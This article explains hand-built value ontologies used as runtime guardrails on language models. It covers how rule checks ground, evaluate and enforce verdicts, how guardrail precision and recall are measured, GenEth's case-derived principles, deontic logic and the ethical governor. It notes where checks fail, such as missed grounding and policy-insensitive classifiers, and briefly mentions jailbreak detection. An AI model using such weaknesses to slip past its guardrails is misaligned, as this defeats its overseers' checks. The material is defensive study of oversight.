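# Hand-built value ontologies as runtime ethical checks on language models

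## What a value ontology is and how it checks a language model

A value ontology is an explicit, human-curated set of value terms and the relations or rules among them, which a program can apply. In knowledge engineering, an ontology is a formal account of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, such as that patients have doctors and drugs treat diseases. A value ontology does the same for concepts such as privacy, harm, consent and permission. Engineers can use one as a runtime check on a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. A runtime check tests a model's input, output or next action while the model is in use, before the result takes effect. Any component around a model that can block, change or flag material in this way is a guardrail, whether or not it contains a value ontology.

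Some value ontologies are ontologies in the strict technical sense. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, built one in OWL, a standard language for web ontologies. Its main classes are norms, agents, values, outcomes and the statements that agents make about them. It has 129 classes and 1,575 axioms (single formal assertions), though most of the axioms come from an imported general-purpose ontology. The team showed that three published theories of value can be represented in it, and left trials in a simulated or deployed system for later. Guardrails on real language models usually use something simpler, such as a page of rules or a list of words. These are also value ontologies in the broad sense, as long as a person wrote them and a program can apply them.

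Values can also get into a model through training. This differs from a runtime check, which applies values to each answer while the model is in use and can stop a bad answer from outside the model. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is a long document on the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Some of its content is as rule-like as anything in a guardrail, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. But after training, the values are encoded in the model's weights, with no assurance that each answer complies. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". The same text could serve as a runtime check if a separate program compared every answer with it.

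### Grounding, evaluation, enforcement

Every runtime check has three steps. Grounding turns the text or action into the terms the rules use. Evaluation applies the rules to those terms and produces a verdict. Enforcement carries out the verdict, which may be to allow, block or rewrite the output, or to escalate it to a person.

Suppose a woman logs in to her own account on a clinic's chatbot and asks when her mother's next appointment is. The model drafts a reply saying that her mother has an oncology appointment on Tuesday at ten. The clinic's ontology contains a rule against disclosing a patient's health information to anyone else unless the patient's file includes a consent that names the recipient.

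To apply that rule, the grounding step has to supply four facts: the reply contains health information, the information is about the mother, the recipient is the daughter, and the file contains no consent. A database lookup can supply the last two. Deciding whether the reply contains health information takes judgement, because it names no disease or drug but mentions an oncology appointment, which suggests that the mother may have cancer. A grounding program that only searches for diagnoses will miss this, and then even a well-written rule won't fire.

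Given the four facts, evaluation is mechanical, and the verdict is "forbidden". But the designers must still choose how the check treats missing consent. OWL makes an open-world assumption, which means that a fact absent from the record is unknown, not false, so an OWL reasoner would not infer that the daughter lacks consent just because it found none. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found this assumption limiting and proposed adding a second language that treats the record as complete. A clinic would want a cautious setting called default-deny, in which the check refuses anything the rules do not explicitly permit.

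The last step is enforcement. If the system blocks the reply, the daughter gets only a refusal. A rewrite could tell her that the clinic needs her mother's permission first, and escalation would pass the question to a receptionist. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small rule language built around this step for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to pause and ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or make a language model re-examine the plan.

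Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that gates which must decide before an irreversible action goes through cannot enforce some reasonable policies. One example is "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." At the moment of payment, the policy has not been violated yet, so the gate has no reason to block. If it blocks anyway, it also stops the users who would have confirmed.

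Grounding is usually less reliable than deduction, though. Ray describes an assistant with access to email and payments. A program can check a cap on total transfers to one recipient exactly, because the check is arithmetic. But a ban on emailing personal information to strangers depends on whether a message "contains" personal information, which only a fallible judge can decide. Ray's guarantees for rule-based gates therefore hold relative to the facts the gate receives. If those facts are wrong, a valid deduction from them still gives the wrong verdict.

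A worked case of grounding by vocabulary shows how this happens. De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano (2022), in *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology*, describe a program that converts a sentence into a graph, looks up each element in a value ontology and attaches whatever value labels it finds. Their sentence is "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship." The word "protest" brings up the label Subversion, and "dictatorship" brings up Oppression. Both are reasonable as a record of which values are in play. But the labels carry no trace of the word "against", and a guardrail that blocked text on the label Oppression would block a sentence opposing it. (The tool's purpose was to detect values in text, and its makers did not propose blocking anything.)

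*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) treats a value as a label that takes on meaning only within a specific domain. "Privacy" in a clinic has little in common with "privacy" in a public register of company directors except the name. This adds to the difficulty of parsing, because someone has to define what the value means again for each new use.

### Symbolic checks, learned classifiers and mixtures

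A symbolic check deduces its verdict from explicit rules. A learned classifier is trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories, and no explicit rule lies behind its verdict. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, between deductive and inductive guardrails, and argues that only deductive ones can rule an action out. Induction from examples, like training the model itself, only makes a bad action less likely. However, a classifier can process ordinary prose that no one has translated into formal terms, which a purely symbolic check cannot do.

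Most working systems mix the two, and it matters where the learned part sits:

- It can do the grounding. *ConceptGuard* (2025) uses learned detectors for concepts associated with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and puts simple logical rules on top, such as "block if any detector fires".
- It can replace the rules at runtime. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes constitutional classifiers, whose makers use natural-language rules to generate training examples. The rules shape the classifier, but the classifier alone gives the verdict.
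- It can read the rules at runtime. *LPG* (2026) describes "policy-aware" guardrails, which are models that take a written policy along with the text to judge, so that a change of policy needs no retraining.

That last arrangement seems to combine the advantages of both, but it needs testing. If a guardrail applies the policy it is given, changing the rule that an unsafe sample violates should change the verdict. *LPG* reports that for some existing guardrails the verdict stays the same, which suggests that they respond to the general look of the content rather than to the policy's clauses.

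Papers disagree on how to classify these hybrids. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, classes NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's programmable toolkit, as "loosely coupled" neural-symbolic. Hong and colleagues class it as a neural guardrail because running its rules involves language models as judges. This stricter classification is the useful one for anyone who wants a guarantee, because a single fallible step between the text and the verdict means the result is no longer guaranteed.

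### Four forms of representation

Value ontologies for runtime checks come in four main forms.

A system of *weighted duties* gives each value a numerical weight and adds up an action's weighted scores. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such weighting or ordering schemes as one way to turn values into "explicit computable constructs". Suppose the clinic gives preventing harm a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1. Telling a paramedic about a patient's allergy might score +2 on harm prevention and −2 on privacy. The total is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, so the chatbot should tell the paramedic. Weights handle conflicts between values well, but someone has to justify the weights chosen.

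*Deontic rules*, such as the clinic's disclosure rule, state what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They are named after deontic logic, the logic of those three notions. Applying them doesn't involve computing a sum, and the author must decide in advance which rule takes priority when two conflict.

*Lexicons* are lists of words, each assigned to one or more moral categories, sometimes with weights. A lexicon mostly does grounding, finding the value terms in a text quickly and with little computation. Evaluation is then little more than counting those terms.

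*Written policies* are natural-language rules on what content or conduct is allowed, often organised around a hazard taxonomy (a fixed list of kinds of harmful content). They are the easiest form to write, but they leave both grounding and evaluation to the reader, which in a guardrail is normally another language model.

### Measuring whether a check works

Evaluators score a check by running it on outputs that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. They count the harmful outputs it flags (true positives, TP), the harmful outputs it misses (false negatives, FN), the harmless outputs it flags (false positives, FP) and the harmless outputs it lets pass (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are all calculated from these counts.

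A hypothetical check catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The table gives its scores on 10,000 outputs when 1% are harmful and when half are.

| Measure | Formula | 1% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 31% | 98% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
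| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and (1 − false positive rate) | 94% | 94% |

If 1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, the check flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 288 flags, about 31%, are correct. The check is the same in both columns, but here harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones so heavily that a 2% error rate on them produces more false flags than correct ones. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows the same effect with a toy classifier whose precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33 when positives become scarcer, while its recall, false positive rate and accuracy stay the same.

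This matters because safety test sets are often balanced between harmful and harmless items. There is a decent reason to balance them, since a model that flags everything would score well on a test made only of harmful items, as Hu (2026) points out in *Safety-Flag*. But a model with an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced set can still be wrong in two out of three of its flags when deployed.

Recall is close to meaningless on its own. One of the rules in *ConceptGuard* catches 92.8% of harmful prompts but also flags 91.2% of safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 51%, about the same as chance. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't show whether the errors are misses or false alarms. Hu tested general-purpose language models as moderators on seven benchmarks and found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Which model is better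 depends on the setting. If misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo was the best choice in Hu's comparison when at most 5% of the content was harmful, even though it missed more than half of the harmful items.

A check's score also depends on the test set, so a single recall figure for ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, would be of little use to a buyer. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small version blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries with a false positive rate of 1.3%. In Hu's tests, a larger version missed 50.2% of harmful items, and Hu notes that its policy covers only four types of harm.

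AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to checks that output a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A random scorer gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. Most symbolic checks don't output a score, so each has a single recall and false positive rate. The fair way to compare one with a classifier is to set the classifier's threshold to give the same false positive rate, then compare recall.

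Ray shows that for a single decision with fixed information, there is a minimum false positive rate at each level of recall, and no rule or wrapper using the same information can lower it. A hand-built rule may still outperform a badly trained classifier, but to beat a well-trained one, it generally needs information the classifier doesn't receive, such as the consent record in the clinic's file.

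Three questions apply to every design, from the machine ethics program GenEth to the guardrail policies of 2026. The first is coverage, the share of situations arising in use for which the representation gives the correct verdict, including situations its designers did not foresee. The second is upkeep, which someone has to pay for. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues that rules for context-dependent values need an exhaustive set of conditions and become hard to maintain as systems grow or values shift. The third is how the check compares with a learned classifier on the same items at the same false positive rate.

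## GenEth: principles derived from ethicists' cases

GenEth is a program that learns to rank pairs of actions by using cases that ethicists have already decided. Anderson and Anderson (2014) offered it as a tool for people who build care robots, self-driving cars and other autonomous machines, years before chatbots came into wide use. As with the clinic's weighted duties, each action gets a numerical score on each value. GenEth then ranks the actions using thresholds it has learned from the ethicists' answers, rather than by adding up the scores.

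### Ross's duties and MedEthEx

The moral theory behind GenEth comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930) that several duties can apply to the same act and conflict. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose has a duty to turn up, but should break the promise if doing so would prevent a serious accident. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each would determine what someone should do if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. His provisional list consists of fidelity (keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), self-improvement and non-maleficence (not harming others). He thought non-maleficence more binding than beneficence.

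Ross gave no method for deciding between conflicting duties and denied that one existed. He thought the general duties self-evident but regarded a verdict on a particular act as only a probable opinion, like the judgement that a poem is beautiful on the whole. (Particularists go further and doubt general moral principles altogether.) The encyclopedia entry *William David Ross* (2010) recounts a common complaint, shared by John Rawls, that a theory that lists principles without saying how to weigh them is "but half a conception".

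In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe their first program, Jeremy, which followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, and how likely it was. The program multiplied the amount by the likelihood and added up the results for each action. They moved on from utilitarianism because it can justify killing one person to save five. Their next program, MedEthEx, applied numbers to duties instead.

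MedEthEx gives advice on a single dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action has a score from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on each of three duties: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 on autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous, which means that the patient understands the situation and isn't acting under outside pressure, pain or irrational fear. Otherwise, accepting scores +1.

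The team trained the program on four cases. The table shows, for each duty, the right action's score minus the wrong action's score.

| Training case | Right action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-held religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Refuses minor symptom relief because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
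| 3. Refuses chemotherapy, wrongly convinced that the cancer is gone | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 4. Refuses simple surgery for a facial growth, probably out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, and so can the lost benefit. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, and from the four cases MedEthEx learned a principle that decides all of them. The worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept the refusal. The right answers came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, so the principle's ability to decide the 14 untrained combinations doesn't show that other ethicists would agree with it.

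Anderson and colleagues reported that giving each duty a fixed weight can't express how the duties relate, and two of the training cases show why. Let n, b and a be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Case 3 requires 2n + 2b − 2a to be positive, so a must be less than n + b. Case 1 requires 3a − 4n − 4b to be positive, so a must be greater than 4/3(n + b). No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

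This depends on the scale, though. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +9 instead of +2, a weighted sum with weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 1 would give the right answer in all 18 combinations. So whoever sets the scales is also making moral decisions, even if the program learns everything else.

The team used inductive logic programming (ILP) instead of weights. ILP is a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that are true of every positive example and of no negative one.

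### GenEth's schema

MedEthEx's designers chose the duties and their scales in advance. GenEth starts with neither and builds both as an ethicist enters cases. Its representation has five parts:

- A *feature* is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm. An integer records the degree to which it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
- A *duty* is an obligation to maximise or minimise a feature. If the duty is to maximise, its score equals the feature's. If the duty is to minimise, the sign flips.
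- An *action* is a row of duty scores. Nothing else about the action counts.
- A *case* compares two actions. It is the row of differences between their duty scores.
- A *principle* is a test on those differences that comes out true when the first action is ethically preferable to the second.

The test has this form:

p(a₁, a₂) is true if (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₘ ≥ v₁,ₘ) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ vₙ,₁ and … and Δdₘ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

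Here Δd₁ is action a₁'s score on duty 1 minus a₂'s score on it, and so on for all m duties. Each v is a lower bound that the program learns, and each bracket is a clause. Action a₁ passes a clause if it meets every bound in it, and it only has to pass one clause. A bound of 1 means a₁ must do better than a₂ on that duty, a bound of −1 means it may do slightly worse, and a bound at the bottom of the scale imposes no condition.

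### Learning from six driving cases

The paper's worked example is a car that can take over from its driver. The car has five duties, and the scores below list them in this order: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to people. The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| Case | Take control | Leave to driver | Better action | Difference |
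|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Object ahead; the driver moves into a clear lane | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. Hay bale ahead, vehicle close behind, no way to change lanes; the driver starts to brake | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
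| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Person ahead, no way to change lanes; the driver hasn't braked | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

GenEth begins with Case 1, which needs only the first three duties, so its difference is (0, 0, 2). The program swaps the two actions to create a negative case, (0, 0, −2). The principle has to be true of the positive case and false of the negative one. GenEth first sets every bound to its minimum, (−2, −2, −2), which makes the principle true of every case. Then it raises bounds until the principle is false of the negative case. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough.

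Case 2 adds (0, 2, −2) and its negative, (0, −2, 2), and GenEth starts again from the lowest bounds. A clause that requires at least −1 on both lane and autonomy excludes the two negative cases, but it also excludes Case 2, which has −2 on autonomy. So the program adds another clause to cover Case 2 and raises its lane bound to 1, because a bound of −1 or 0 would still admit the negative of Case 1, whose lane difference is 0. The principle is now (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1.

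Case 3 introduces speed and imminent harm, but the existing clauses give the right answer, so the principle stays the same. In Case 4 the ethicist needs finer distinctions, because there is a risk of collision whatever the car does. The scales for collisions and harm widen from ±1 to ±2, and the program adds a clause about collisions.

GenEth also checks for contradictions, where two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, and prompts the ethicist to resolve them. Suppose the ethicist had entered only one feature, driver autonomy. Cases 1 and 2 would then have the same scores, 1 for leaving the driver in control and −1 for taking control, but different right answers. Unless one of those answers is a mistake, the cases must differ in some way that the scores don't capture. Here, the missing feature is staying in lane.

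Sometimes the relevant feature is present but its scale is too coarse. An ethicist might want the car to take over from a driver who greatly exceeds the speed limit, but not from one who slightly exceeds it. These two cases contradict each other if the scale has only one degree of speeding, and adding a second degree removes the contradiction.

After all six cases, GenEth's principle has five clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these is true:

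1. It is at least 1 better on staying in lane.
2. It is at least 1 better on preventing collisions.
3. It is at least 1 better on preventing imminent harm.
4. It is at least 1 better on keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 worse on preventing imminent harm.
5. It is no more than 1 worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and imminent harm.

This is true of all six cases and false of their negatives. (The paper assigns Case 1 to clause 4 and Case 5 to clause 5, but the clauses as printed fit them the other way round.)

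Autonomy appears only in clause 5, so the car takes over rather easily. If taking control scores 1 on speed and leaving the driver in control scores −1, a takeover is preferable under clause 4, however slight the speeding. An ethicist who disagreed would have to enter slight speeding as a new case, and GenEth would then raise the speed bound in clause 4 from 1 to 3.

### A swerve the cases don't cover

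Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover every situation an assisted-driving system might encounter. An obvious one to test is a conflict between staying in lane and avoiding a collision. Suppose the car must either swerve out of its lane or hit an object in the road. Swerving scores 1 on avoiding collisions and −1 on staying in lane, and not swerving scores the reverse. Both actions score the same on the other duties.

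Swerving minus staying is (2, −2, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies clause 2, so swerving is preferable to staying. But staying minus swerving is (−2, 2, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies clauses 1 and 5, so staying is also preferable to swerving. When each action is preferable to the other, GenEth treats them as equally good.

The problem is more serious if the object is a person. Staying in lane then does badly on imminent harm and fails clause 5, but it still passes clause 1, which concerns only the lane. The principle therefore ranks hitting the person as no worse than swerving around them.

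The training cases allow this because none of them sets lane-keeping against a collision. In Cases 4 and 6, the driver can't change lanes. In Case 1, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, but the two actions have the same collision score and the same lane score, so both differences are zero and the program learns nothing about the trade-off. One more case, with swerving as the right answer, would fix the problem by adding a collision bound to clauses 1 and 5, but someone has to think of that case.

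Another problem arises with three or more actions, because the driving principle isn't transitive. Anderson and Anderson describe the ranking a principle gives as transitive, which matters because they want machines to use it to sort whole lists of possible actions. Suppose three actions differ only in lane-keeping, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. Clause 5 tolerates a shortfall of 1, so the action at 0 counts as equal to each of the others. But it doesn't tolerate a shortfall of 2, so the action at −1 ranks below the one at 1. A sorting program that compares only neighbours could therefore leave the worst action at the top.

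### The Ethical Turing Test

To compare GenEth's principles with expert opinion, Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test", a variant of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. The test gives ethicists and the program the same dilemmas, and the program passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicists'. The paper sets no threshold for "significant".

Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions across four domains: medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (The paper's wording implies 28 questions in each domain, but its totals only make sense if there were 28 altogether.) The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

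The result is weaker than it looks. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, where GenEth reproduces the project's answers by design. Those questions test whether other ethicists share the project's judgements, but not how well a principle handles new situations. Even the new questions could be close to the training cases. One of the two about driving was the hay bale case without the vehicle behind.

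Refused treatment, the dilemma in MedEthEx, caused the most disagreement. Anderson and colleagues had picked biomedical ethics partly because they thought its experts agreed more than those in other areas of applied ethics. Over the whole test, the ethicist who dissented most often matched the program on 75% of questions.

Anderson and Anderson reply that a machine is unlikely to work on such a sensitive question, and that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They repeat the point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where they recommend keeping humans in the loop in such cases. For a runtime check, that would mean escalating the decision to a person. But a GenEth principle doesn't record which of its clauses rest on a contested case, so the system can't use it to decide when to escalate. As a remedy,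 the 2014 paper suggests attaching a probability to each clause, based on how large a majority of ethicists supported the cases behind it.

The paper also predicts that agreement would rise if the questions emphasized the ethical features more. That's probably true, but the ethicists would then have part of the grounding done for them, which a machine in use would not.

### The case for inductive logic programming

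A statistical classifier could also learn from ethicists' answers, but Anderson and Anderson preferred inductive logic programming (ILP), partly because there are few cases on which ethicists agree. They had six such cases for driving, while later moral classifiers learned from huge collections of crowd judgements.

They also wanted a machine that could explain its choices. Support vector machines, a common type of classifier at the time, can handle duties that interact in complicated ways, but it is very hard to see why they give a particular answer. Researchers can extract rules from them afterwards, but those rules may overlap or leave gaps, or the extraction may use up cases needed for training. Decision trees produce readable rules directly. On the driving cases, though, the tree's rule covered fewer examples outside the training set than GenEth's principle did, and it was harder to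 understand.

The comparison with decision trees isn't very convincing, because covering more examples only helps if the answers are right, and in the swerving example GenEth's wide coverage is the problem. A better argument for GenEth is that its principles can be explained, since each clause traces back to the cases that produced it. An engineer who wants to know why the car might stay in its lane and hit someone can follow clause 1 back to Case 2, where the driver is weaving about on an empty road. The engineer can then see that the case had nothing to do with danger, and what kind of case to add. A classifier might well have the same flaw, but finding the cause would take much longer.

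### What a language model would have to supply

GenEth does not process text, so someone must turn a situation into two rows of integers before it can give a verdict. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) found that the systems they surveyed, including GenEth, mostly assumed that the information would already be in a usable form, or had very simple ways of producing it.

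Health workers using MedEthEx answered questions, and the program converted their answers into integer duty scores. Anderson and colleagues gave this need for human input as one reason to start with a program that advises humans instead of one that acts alone.

The approach was later applied to machines that act. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, ran it on a simulated robot and a real one. Dennis and Fisher describe an earlier simulated version with six options, such as recharging or alerting an overseer if something was wrong. That version's features included readiness, which depends mostly on the robot's charge, and "good", which no sensor measures.

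Assessing the ethics of a text is more like judging whether something is good than like reading a battery level. If GenEth were used to check the clinic's chatbot, a language model would first have to propose a pair of actions, because GenEth only ranks actions against each other and can't reject a single draft reply. It could compare telling the daughter about the oncology appointment with asking for the mother's permission first. If both options were bad, it would still pick one.

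The model would then have to identify every feature that matters, including any that the ethicists never entered, and score both actions on each. For example, it would have to choose whether mentioning the appointment violates the mother's privacy to degree 1 or degree 2. There may be no true answer, but the model has to apply the same standard to the next patient, or the learned bounds become meaningless.

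A one-point change in a score can reverse the verdict. In MedEthEx's chemotherapy case, accepting the refusal scores +1 on autonomy because the patient is in denial, and the right action is to try again. If a language model classified the refusal in the same conversation as a considered choice, it would enter +2. The difference in favour of accepting would then be (−2, −2, 3), which satisfies the clause learned from the religious patient, and the advice would change to accepting the refusal, even though the deduction is valid in both cases.

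Language models can now attempt this kind of translation. In the experiments in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), Gemma-4 31B extracts ethical dilemmas from passages of text and writes each one as logical constraints, with one set for the facts and one for each of the two competing duties. The constraints then go to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. Z3 can establish that two duties conflict, given the facts as the model wrote them, but no solver can check whether those facts match the passage. The prompt also tells the model to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, so some of the conflicts may come from the instructions rather than the text. Another limitation is that the model writes the facts as true-or-false statements, while GenEth needs degrees.

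*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model earlier in the process, to help write the rules. A domain expert describes a robot's task and names principles such as beneficence and privacy, and the system drafts specific ethical rules to fit, which saves much of the labour of writing them by hand. The expert can then review the rules, and still has to decide which ones take priority before a planning program applies them.

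## Rule engines for duties: from the ethical governor to a Prolog layer for text

GenEth derives its principle from cases, whereas the designers of a rule engine write the duties themselves and decide which one takes priority when they conflict. The program then applies them. Researchers have built such engines for a simulated armed drone, for an agent that plays Pac-Man and, in 2025, for the answers of a language model. The rules are fairly simple in each case, but supplying the facts is much harder when the engine deals with text.

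### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic can define prohibition and permission in terms of obligation. Let O(p) mean that p is obligatory. Then p is forbidden if not doing p is obligatory, and p is permitted if not doing p isn't obligatory. In symbols, F(p) = O(¬p) and P(p) = ¬O(¬p).

Under this definition, the clinic's chatbot may send a reply whenever no rule forbids it. Logicians call this weak permission. A strong permission is an explicit rule that allows something, usually as an exception to a ban. A default-deny check allows only actions that have a strong permission.

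Standard deontic logic, the first formal system of this kind, adds some principles that look harmless. One is that whatever an obligatory act logically implies is also obligatory. Another is that nobody has an obligation both to do something and not to do it. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, sort the resulting puzzles by the principle at fault. For example, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, which someone could apparently fulfil by burning it. (This is Ross's paradox, after the legal philosopher Alf Ross, not W. D. Ross.)

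Contrary-to-duty obligations cause more serious trouble. These are duties that arise only when someone breaks another duty, and real policies often contain them. A clinic might forbid its chatbot to disclose health information, and also require it to notify the patient if it does. The classic example is Forrester's paradox:

1. Smith must not murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he must murder him gently.
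3. Smith murders Jones.

It follows from 2 and 3 that Smith must murder Jones gently. Murdering someone gently implies murdering them, so Smith must murder Jones, which contradicts 1. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so every other act becomes obligatory too.

An engine that treats the second duty as an exception to the first will miss some violations of the first. Suppose the rules for a holiday cottage say that it must have no fence, that any fence must be white, and that a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The rule about the sea is an exception, so an owner by the sea who puts up a fence doesn't break the first rule. An inland owner with a white fence does break it, though less badly than one with a green fence. If the engine stored the rule about white fences as an exception, it would report no violation for the inland white fence.

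### Rules that give way to stronger rules

Rule engines avoid some of these problems with defeasible rules. The logic in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) has three kinds of rule. A strict rule's conclusion always follows from its conditions, while a defeasible rule's conclusion follows unless there is evidence against it. A defeater proves nothing itself but can block a defeasible rule, which makes it a natural way to write a permission. Whoever writes the rules can also rank them, so that a stronger rule defeats a weaker one.

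The clinic might have these:

- r1 (defeasible): if a reply contains a patient's health information, do not send it.
- r2 (defeater): if the patient's file contains a consent that names the recipient, sending is allowed.
- r3 (defeasible, ranked above r1): if the recipient is a paramedic treating the patient, send it.

To prove that something is obligatory, the program first looks for a supporting rule whose conditions hold. It then collects every rule for the opposite conclusion. Each of those must either fail to apply or lose to a stronger rule that does apply.

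When the daughter asks about her mother's appointment and there is no consent, r1 applies and nothing opposes it, so the chatbot must not send the reply. With a consent on file, r2 blocks r1. The chatbot may then send the reply but has no duty to, because r2 is a defeater and can't create one. When a paramedic asks, r1 and r3 both apply, but r3 ranks higher, so the chatbot must send the reply.

If the author forgets to rank r3 above r1, the program can prove neither the duty to send nor the duty not to send. A check that allows whatever it can't prove forbidden would then send the reply, while a default-deny check would withhold it from the paramedic. The missing ranking might not cause an error message, so the clinic might not notice it until a case like this came up.

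### The ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a runtime check for armed robots. The ethical governor is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. It sits between the program that controls the robot and the hardware that carries out the program's commands, and can stop a lethal action before it happens.

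The rules come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for a particular mission. Each one is a constraint with a fixed set of data fields. This is the one that protects cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
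| Logical form | The robot has identified the target AND the target is close to a cultural landmark |

Another field assigns the constraint to a class, such as proportionality or military necessity, and the class affects only the order of processing. The origin and the descriptions are for human readers, so an operator can find out why the governor blocked an action. Constraints from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, and two people must approve any change to them. Mission rules go into a short-term store.

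Grounding is the job of a separate module. It takes the sensor data, the proposed action and the mission information and produces statements such as "target within kill zone". It does this afresh each time the controller proposes something. The governor then asks four questions in order:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Are all active prohibitions false?
3. Is at least one active obligation to use force true?
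4. Is there a weapon and a release position that breaks no prohibition and keeps the expected damage within the limit for a target of this importance?

The robot fires only if every answer is yes. The third question makes this stricter than an ordinary default-deny check, because the robot needs an obligation to fire, not just permission. Prohibitions always override obligations, so the governor needs no ranking of individual rules. Consequences matter only at the fourth step, when the governor estimates casualties and structural damage for each option the rules allow.

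If an answer is no, the governor suppresses the attack and the robot returns to its mission. If the attack would violate a constraint, the governor also reports that constraint to the planning system so that the robot or a human commander can look for an alternative.

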